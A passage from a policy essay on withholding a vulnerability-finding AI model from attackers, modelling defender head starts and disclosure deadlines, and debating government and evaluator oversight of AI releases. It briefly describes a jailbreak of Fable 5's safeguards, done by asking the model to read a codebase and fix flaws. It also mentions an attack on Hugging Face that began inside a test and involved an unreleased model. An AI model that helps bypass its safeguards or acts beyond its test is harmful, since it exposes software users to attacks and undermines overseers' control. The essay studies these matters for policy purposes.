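Anthropic could search such products itself and send the makers its findings without giving them the model. But since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A warning to a Chinese router maker would therefore probably reach the Chinese government well before most owners had a patch, and the government could use the flaw for spying. But if Anthropic said nothing, criminals might find the flaw before the maker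 does. The case for a warning is strongest when the devices are common outside China and criminals are likely to find the flaw soon anyway.

### Governments that also attack

The US government's involvement in the programme raises a similar problem. The Pentagon was among the participants, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, joined in June.

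A military organisation has large networks to protect, so it has good reason to want the model. But it may also want to attack an enemy's networks, and unpatched flaws in common software help it do that. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept such a flaw in Windows secret for years. Hackers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. The following month, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals, although Microsoft had issued a patch in March.

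One response is that leading governments already have skilled hackers, so access to Mythos Preview adds less to their attacks than to a criminal's. But a model that searches for software flaws cheaply could still greatly increase an agency's stock of them. Anthropic also said that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it may be less wary of their military use of AI than a neutral party would be.

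The agency's role should matter more than whether it belongs to a friendly government. ENISA helps European countries defend themselves and has no mission to attack anyone, so it poses much less of this risk than a defence ministry. Government teams that test defences by simulating attacks can also apply for the middle tier of Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic says they must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement helps keep the tests lawful, but it doesn't oblige a team to report a flaw it finds in software that other people use.

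It may be difficult to check how a government uses the model, because some organisations are exempt from Anthropic's rule that it keeps users' data. If a defence ministry were exempt, Anthropic would have no record of what the ministry was searching for. A developer that cannot inspect an agency's use of the model could instead offer the agency a scanner that works only on its own systems.

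## Setting the length of the head start

A developer that gives some defenders first use of a model has to decide when everyone else gets it. The first users need enough time to fix flaws, but if the wait is too long, other defenders go without the model needlessly and attackers may find a substitute anyway. Security researchers face a smaller version of this problem when they find a flaw in someone else's software and must decide how long to keep it secret.

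### Why researchers set deadlines

A researcher who publishes a software flaw at once tells attackers about it before a patch exists. If the flaw stays secret forever, customers can't protect themselves, and the software's maker can put off the repair because those customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice in 2008 and found that a deadline between the two extremes works best. The deadline has to give the maker enough time to write a patch but not enough to ignore the problem. Ninety days, sometimes with another 30, became the norm.

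According to Landolt and colleagues, such a deadline protects users under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must be able to patch it before somebody else discovers it. And once the patch is out, users must install it faster than attackers can work out the flaw from it.

AI weakens all three conditions, because a model that finds a flaw for a researcher can find the same flaw for an attacker. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that her team, Google's Project Zero, now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. She thinks it reasonable, though not exactly right, to assume that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately.

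Faster rediscovery makes a long deadline more dangerous. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any month, they have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it before a three-month deadline. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the three-month chance is 49 per cent, and cutting the deadline to one month reduces the chance that attackers find the flaw in time to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026.

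| | Earlier deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days to patch, plus 30 for users to install | 90 days in all, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high or critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days from January 2027 |

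A shorter deadline helps only if the software maker can meet it. Otherwise the researcher tells attackers about an unpatched flaw they might not have found. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects overworked maintainers eventually to "burn out and give up". Software makers told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could also lead them to fix flaws with a publication date before more serious ones without one. Some might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

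Project Zero shortened its deadline in steps. Anthropic moved faster but allowed more exceptions. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and more for unusually difficult repairs. Anthropic has good reason to be flexible, since many of its reports go to volunteers.

Each disclosure deadline covers a single flaw. Once attackers have a model as good as the defenders', they can search for other flaws themselves, even if researchers keep their own findings secret. Landolt and colleagues therefore apply the reasoning behind disclosure deadlines to the model itself, and ask how long its developer should keep it from attackers while defenders use it.

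### A race between defender and attacker

Their answer comes from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision first and the others respond to it. The developer moves first, and a defender and an attacker then race over the same few flaws. Each round of the game represents a week:

1. The developer sets a window. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker keeps the previous generation until the window ends and the new model becomes public.
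2. Each week, the defender and the attacker can each attempt one step on one flaw. The better a player's model is at that step, the more likely the attempt is to succeed.
3. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually over nine weeks.
4. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. After a patch ships, the attacker can work backwards from it instead.
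5. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage shrinks as more users install the patch.
6. The developer compares every possible window, including immediate release and never releasing the model to anyone, and picks the one that leaves the defender best off after subtracting a cost for each week of delay.

The defender takes longer than the attacker because it has more steps to complete. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average time for all the steps is the sum of their 1/κ values. Landolt and colleagues estimate that with Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31 per cent chance each week of finding a flaw and, once it has found one, a 26 per cent chance each week of writing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks on average. The defender's weekly chances are 31 per cent for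 finding the flaw, 31 per cent for writing the patch and 37 per cent for testing it. With one more week to ship the patch, the defender needs about 10.2 weeks on average, even though each of its steps is at least as likely to succeed in a given week as either of the attacker's.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, gives these averages for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
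|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes both faster, but it doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead.

The full game, which also lets the attacker exploit shipped patches, gives a similar result. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from exploiting one wholly unpatched flaw for a week. When the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fell to 9.5 and the attack frequency to 0.26. The gap between the two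 sides' models protected the defender, while improving both models together helped very little.

Landolt and colleagues then asked how long Anthropic should have kept Mythos Preview exclusive to defenders. For two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduced the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and the defender's losses by 3.48. They set the penalty for delay at 0.05 a week, or 1.2 over the 24 weeks, which leaves a net gain of about 2.3.

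They also checked whether early access for defenders would still be best if their estimates of the models' abilities were wrong. For each of four steps from one model to a better one, they drew 150 sets of abilities from the range of their estimates and solved the game again with each set. Early access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws, and in 95 per cent for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But these tests used only one flaw, and the typical best window for Mythos Preview under that condition was 12 weeks.

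### How much weight the 168 days can bear

Adding a single flaw to the game doubled the best window from 12 weeks to 24, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a recommendation. The game becomes too large to solve with more than about three flaws, but Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 serious ones in a few weeks. They could also work on many at once, whereas the defender in the game takes one action a week.

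The estimate of losses from delay is another weak point. Nobody has measured these losses, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited window comes out best. Higher losses make the best window shorter. The researchers acknowledge this and claim to have identified a good strategy, not a precise duration.

To estimate the models' abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played a panel of five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and converted benchmark results into weekly chances of success. Asking one model to play five people probably produces less disagreement than asking five people, because all five share the same training and blind spots. The 80 to 95 per cent therefore measures how sensitive the result is to the panel's disagreements, not the probability that early access is the right policy.

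The game also assumes that, during the window, nobody steals the model, no participant leaks it, and no rival publishes an equivalent. If Anthropic had started a 168-day window on 7 April 2026, it would have ended on 22 September. More than three weeks before that date, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Some of the other simplifications partly cancel out, because the game exaggerates the harm by assuming that the attacker cares only about damage and not expense, and exaggerates the defence by assuming that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. The most important assumption is that the attacker's path is shorter than the defender's. Commey points out that a real attacker also has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid being caught. If those steps take long enough, the defender's disadvantage shrinks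 or disappears, and releasing a model to both sides at once does less harm than Landolt and colleagues calculate.

Their general conclusion is still plausible for widely used software, where makers have to test a patch carefully and millions of people have to install it. When Landolt and colleagues varied each ability in the game in turn, the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the defender's losses. A developer may therefore achieve more by helping maintainers test patches than by just making everyone else wait longer.

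### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey's model includes the substitutes that Landolt and colleagues leave out. In his account, a head start succeeds only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. Suppose defenders complete their work at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. If both rates are constant and independent, the probability of success is

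μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers found a substitute if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that, by the end of the window, either defenders have finished or attackers have found a substitute.

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means sophisticated attackers need a little over a year on average. The table combines it with two values of μ chosen for illustration. Defenders need six months on average if μ is 2, and three months if μ is 4. Commey's baseline for μ, 2.5, is also an assumption.

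| Length of the window | Chance of success if μ = 2 | Chance of success if μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 27% | 46% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
| 12 months | 64% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% |

Each extra month of exclusive access adds less to the chance of success than the month before. With μ at 2, extending the window from six months to twelve raises that chance from 52 to 64 per cent, and no extension can raise it above 68. Keeping the window at six months but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74 per cent. A developer with slow partners should therefore spend money on getting patches written and installed faster before it considers extending their exclusive access.

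If attackers are much faster than defenders, the window does little good. Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one does no better. The formula also shows why a head start suits biology poorly. If defenders needed five years to prepare a vaccine and attackers found a substitute at Commey's baseline rate, even an unlimited window would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time.

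The formula describes one typical deployment, so it can't be used to calculate how many of the people at risk are protected. It also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the chosen defenders, both of which would lower the chance of success. But defenders who finish late may still prevent some attacks, since few attackers attack all their targets on the day they get a new tool.

### Nine weeks in practice

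Axios reported that Claude Fable 5, the first model of Mythos Preview's class to go on general sale, came out on 9 June 2026. That was 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, just over a third of the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

The public release of Fable 5 left most of the defenders' advantage in place, because attackers who could not get past its safeguards gained little, while the defenders in Project Glasswing moved up to the less restricted Mythos 5. It also ended the wait for people who wanted the model for other work. If Fable 5 had given attackers everything Mythos Preview could do, nine weeks would have been a very short head start. In the game, the defender needs about ten weeks on average to ship a patch for one flaw, and users need up to nine more to install it.

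It is therefore hard to say exactly when the defenders' lead began and ended. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April. Their lead over some attackers may have narrowed in June, when someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and the model went offline. By late August, about 20 weeks after the April announcement, anyone with enough computing power could run GLM-5.3. For attackers who could neither steal a model nor defeat its safeguards, the lead probably lasted for most of those 20 weeks. That is not far short of 24 weeks, but Anthropic did not choose the length, which depended on how well the safeguards held and when a Chinese company decided to publish its model.

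This experience supports separating two decisions that the game treats as one: when to sell a model widely and when to unlock its most dangerous abilities. A developer with good safeguards can sell the model widely while attackers are still locked out of those abilities. Otherwise, it has to make everybody wait for the slowest defenders.

### A fixed date or a set of conditions

A developer can announce an end date for the head start, or it can name conditions that must be met first. Anthropic chose conditions. In its April announcement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of Mythos Preview's class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

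The main advantage of ending a head start on a set date is that nobody has to negotiate whether it is over. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a software maker to settle whether the maker had fixed a single flaw. With several new flaws a week, Project Zero's Silvanovich found such negotiations increasingly unmanageable. Her team will still record whether a maker has fixed a flaw, but it will publish on the same day either way. A date also lets defenders plan their work and gives them a reason to hurry.

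However, developers can miss their own deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic had not published by its own 90-day deadline, and another 168 were due to reach it in the next 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws on time and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay is understandable, because publishing on schedule might have exposed users who had no patch. But a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to take the next one seriously. Making the deadline public was still useful, because it allowed an outsider to notice the delay.

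A fixed date for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is much riskier than a fixed date for publishing a bug. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the one organisation that can write the patch, while a model's release date affects thousands of organisations, many of which have no access to the model and may not know there is a deadline. If the date arrives too early, attackers gain a tool for finding every remaining flaw, not just the details of one.

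A developer can make release conditional on what defenders have done. Commey proposes that developers check for tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. This fits his formula, in which a year's head start is worth almost nothing if defenders are slow.

The share of known flaws that maintainers have patched is an obvious but poor measure of when to end the head start. By 2 November they had patched only about 12 per cent of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. If Anthropic had promised to wait until that share reached half, Fable 5 would still have been unavailable. The share also falls when defenders search harder and find more flaws. If maintainers have patched 600 of 1,000 known flaws and a new search finds another 1,000, the share drops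 from 60 to 30 per cent, although nobody is less safe. A developer eager to release its model could raise the share by searching less. A published patch also protects only the people who install it.

As a better measure, the developer could list the serious flaws that defenders found in the most widely used programs during the first month, then track how many users have installed the fixes. New discoveries would go on a separate list. This would show how quickly defenders can turn findings into protection, which is the rate that matters most in Commey's formula, but not how many flaws remain unknown.

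Conditions are also open to generous interpretation, because the developer usually decides when it has met them. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer, itself included, had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were now strong enough and put Fable 5 on sale. The company may have completed its tests in that week, and outside testers had found the safeguards unusually strong. But outsiders could not have predicted the change from Anthropic's stated condition, because the company had not said which test it would use or what score would be good enough.

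The right conditions depend on what the developer is about to allow:

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Admit more defenders | They can keep their access secure and fix what they find | Large, well-staffed organisations pass most easily |
| Release to everyone with safeguards | Skilled outside testers need a long and costly effort to get past the safeguards | Someone may find an easier way after release |
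| Lift the safeguards for everyone | Most users have installed the fixes on a fixed list, or attackers already have a full substitute | A substitute for one task may be poor at another |

A developer needs the least evidence to admit more defenders, because it can withdraw their access. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it planned to prioritize more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Those are sensible groups to admit early, since their repairs or findings protect many other people. A developer needs the most evidence to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

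Dates and conditions also work well together. A developer could set a date for admitting the next group of defenders, and allow itself a short extension if it publishes evidence that the current group is making progress but needs more time. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives maintainers extensions on similar terms, and cuts the deadline to seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw. Similarly, a developer could admit many more defenders within days of learning that attackers have a close substitute for its model, since keeping those defenders out would no longer preserve anyone's lead.

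### How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

A developer can prolong a head start without ever deciding to make it permanent, for example by starting a new window with each new model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 five months after that. Both intervals are shorter than 24 weeks, so if Anthropic had given every model a 24-week window, each new model would have arrived before the previous model's window closed, and the public would always have been at least one model behind.

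A permanent gap leaves most defenders a generation behind as well, because they are outside the chosen group. Their position also gets worse over time, because attackers keep finding substitutes while the most important software, which the chosen group maintains, gets harder to attack. Landolt and colleagues might not object to a permanent gap, because their game has only one defender, and a lasting gap between that defender and the attacker protects people.

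A head start may also never end if ending it depends on a condition that nobody can meet. Waiting until software is safe may be such a condition, because new code brings new flaws and better models find more flaws in old code. Requiring safeguards that nobody can defeat would have the same effect, since Anthropic itself thinks complete protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible.

A developer's financial interests can lead it to make the head start too long or too short. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, its customers' dependence on it and its supply of data about how they use the model. These benefits continue even if the restriction no longer improves anyone's security, so a developer that isn't harmed when excluded defenders are attacked will tend to keep the restriction too long. Landolt and colleagues worry that a developer that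 loses sales during the head start may end it too soon, because most of the benefit of waiting goes to other people.

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to put a Mythos-class model on general sale and did so within nine weeks. It had less reason to hurry to widen access to the version with fewer safeguards, which relatively few customers need. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios in June that there was no clear timeline for doing so. Anthropic opened its tiers for verified security professionals in October. The general public has never had that version, which may be right for a tool that writes exploits on request.

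If a developer keeps a capability from the public permanently, the restriction is no longer a head start, and the developer should stop defending it as one. It needs to argue instead that the harm from opportunistic attackers will outweigh what excluded defenders lose, year after year. To make itself do so, the developer can give each restriction on defenders an expiry date, after which the restriction lapses unless the developer publishes current evidence for renewing it. Releasing a newer model should not extend the restrictions on an older one. Restrictions on access to model weights, and on biological capabilities that could cause an epidemic, should instead stay until someone has shown that lifting them is safe.

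## Who should make the decision

So far, the developer has usually judged how dangerous its own model is, chosen the precautions and decided when to lift them. Critics object to this whether the company halts the model, restricts it or gives defenders first use. They argue that a company that profits from a model should not decide how much risk everyone else bears from it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, as saying that "no industry gets to police itself".

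### The developer's conflict of interest

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $500 million and bring other people benefits worth $1 billion, but has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, more than the total benefit of $1.5 billion, so the developer should not release the model. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $200 million, and releasing the model gives it an expected gain of $300 million. With that incentive, even honest employees might read ambiguous test results a little too favourably and release the model.

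The same incentive can also make a developer too cautious. Giving a small hospital access may prevent a lot of harm but earn the company almost nothing.

In 2026 developers sometimes acted against their immediate commercial interest, as when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI also released the first Astra model after testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale a week after writing that no developer had good enough safeguards for such a model. Either release may have been the right decision, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

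Anthropic came under more commercial pressure in November, when it listed its shares. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced a delay to its next model, so investors did not obviously punish it, though this was only one day's trading after a volatile first week.

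Amodei largely accepts the objection. He wrote in September that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz considered the November remark conclusive.

### What the developer knows

The usual argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows the model best and can act fastest. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after a few days of preliminary tests, when hardly anyone outside the company could have judged the danger. Congress moves much more slowly. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the process "frustratingly slow". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

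However, a developer can share what it knows. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spend weeks attacking the model's safeguards. Developers may also understand their models less well as the models get more capable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it was getting harder to tell why models did what they did (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

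The reply is therefore a good argument for letting a developer stop work immediately without asking anyone. It is a weaker argument for letting the developer alone approve a release, because a release usually takes weeks to prepare, which leaves time for a second opinion.

A second review can prevent many mistakes. If a developer wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous models and an independent reviewer would miss 20 per cent of those, only 2 per cent of dangerous models get through. A second review also holds up more safe models. If the developer and the reviewer each wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe models, nearly 10 per cent will fail at least one review. A second review prevents fewer mistakes if the reviewer relies on the developer's tests, because both may then make the same ones.

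### The order and the directive of June 2026

The US government has tried to arrange such a second opinion. A draft executive order from May would have given it up to 90 days with a powerful new model before release, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version President Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30 days.

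Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls the framework voluntary and says it does not create compulsory licensing.

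Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

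The letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

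Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass sound minor, and it added a new filter before restoring the models, which suggests there was something to fix. But the government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that officials had not even disclosed the order.

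The directive was also badly matched to the danger. The suspected bypass concerned Fable 5, yet defenders lost Mythos 5 too. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models internally, so the order would have done little about a misaligned model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored access the next day.

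Two days before the directive, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. After the directive, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have that power, but under a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Licensing without a statute

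The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. No rule requires developers to ask permission, but a developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's new models within days has a strong reason to seek approval first.

OpenAI's experience supports this. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). A licensing agency might have ordered much the same thing.

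A licensing statute would normally set out what a developer has to show, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal. Developers had none of these protections in June. In early August the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework but did not publish it, so the public could not check whether officials treated every company alike. The informal system showed that a government can stop a release quickly, but it gave developers little guidance on how to avoid this.

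### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company offer a second opinion without giving the government a veto. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

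If these evaluators judged a model dangerous, they could warn the company and eventually the public, but they could not make the company halt anything. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator that can restrict a bank's business.

Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on a dangerous model might otherwise explain how to misuse it. But a company could also use redactions to soften bad news, or delays to withhold it until after a release. A better agreement would let the company remove technical details but not the evaluator's overall conclusion, and would limit how long the company could delay the report.

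Who chooses the evaluators also matters. Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. The Decoder reports that it also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Mowshowitz doubts that reports and audits will have much force without clear standards, because a company could write a report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California law in addition to its own policy.

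Most oversight of AI developers is still voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that focused on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. The White House later told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Democratic senator Schiff (2026) argues for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. His reason is that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and has regretted it.

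### Laws that could compel a halt

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Amodei published his own principles for legislation on 30 November.

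| Arrangement | Who examines the model | What could happen if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, as now | Outside specialists | They warn the company and publish findings, but cannot compel a halt |
| June executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | The order itself gives no power to block release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block the model, but would set no binding safety standards |
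| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer could not release it without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government could block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | The government could block training or deployment |

A power over release can't prevent harm that a model causes before then. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further and would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and officials could require meaningful human oversight of AI research.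 Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three for that reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, shows how easily a law can fail to cover internal use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

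The bill's fines may also be too small. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic was earning about $82 million a day, based on the annualised revenue Mint reported in April. Shutting down one model might cost a company more than the fine, though it would not cost all its revenue.

Amodei's plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a wait before new models help build their successors, and a pace of development tied to progress in safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the last part would let the government stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits but its protections had not improved to match. The risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. Companies would remain liable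 for harm they caused even if they followed the rules.

That last provision addresses the conflict of interest, since a developer that expects to pay for more of the damage has more reason to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But a lawsuit can't recover more than a company has, so liability is a poor substitute for the power to halt a model that could cause enormous damage.

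Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would leave the company no discretion over such systems, but someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

### Objections to government control

Opponents of Amodei's plan worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He thought rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let the leading developers shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

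Many proposals try to limit this by exempting small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Start-ups would lose that protection once they were big enough to compete with the leaders, which is when the established companies would most like to see them burdened. Capture can also make rules too weak. The push to cut the government's 90 days to 14 is at least as worrying a sign of industry influence as Amodei's request for stricter rules.

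Officials have their own conflict of interest, because some of them want hacking tools. Under the June order the NSA sets the threshold for covered models, and the government may have a model for a month before other trusted partners get it. An agency that also attacks foreign networks could use that month to find flaws and keep them secret. The order does provide for limits on the government's use of the models and for a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches. A law could go further by requiring every agency to report the flaws it finds during a review.

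Giving the job to the Commerce Department, as the three main bills would, reduces this conflict but may sacrifice some expertise. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His American AI Security Act would require a 30-day NSA review, which could be extended by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

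Under that bill the developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology says another proposed review would likewise be only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers. A law could limit the missed-deadline rule to hosted models, so that it never allowed a company to publish weights.

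Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, though the emergency power to halt would start almost immediately. Anthropic launched three versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so several more could appear before the Act's other rules applied.

The June directive was fast, but it let officials act without explaining themselves, which is especially dangerous when politics influences their judgement. The administration that shut down Fable 5 over a suspected jailbreak dismissed calls for regulation three months later, when Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". No public evidence shows that politics drove the June decision, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to disprove. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help, and an emergency order could expire unless officials justified it within a few weeks.

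No US agency can compel a halt at a Chinese company. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones, and Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Foreign competition weakens the case for withholding a capability that foreign developers already offer. It gives much less reason to let an American company run a misaligned model on its own network, because the existence of a foreign model does not make the American one safer. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as controlling chip exports or negotiating a halt with another country.

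### A say for the public, inside and outside the United States

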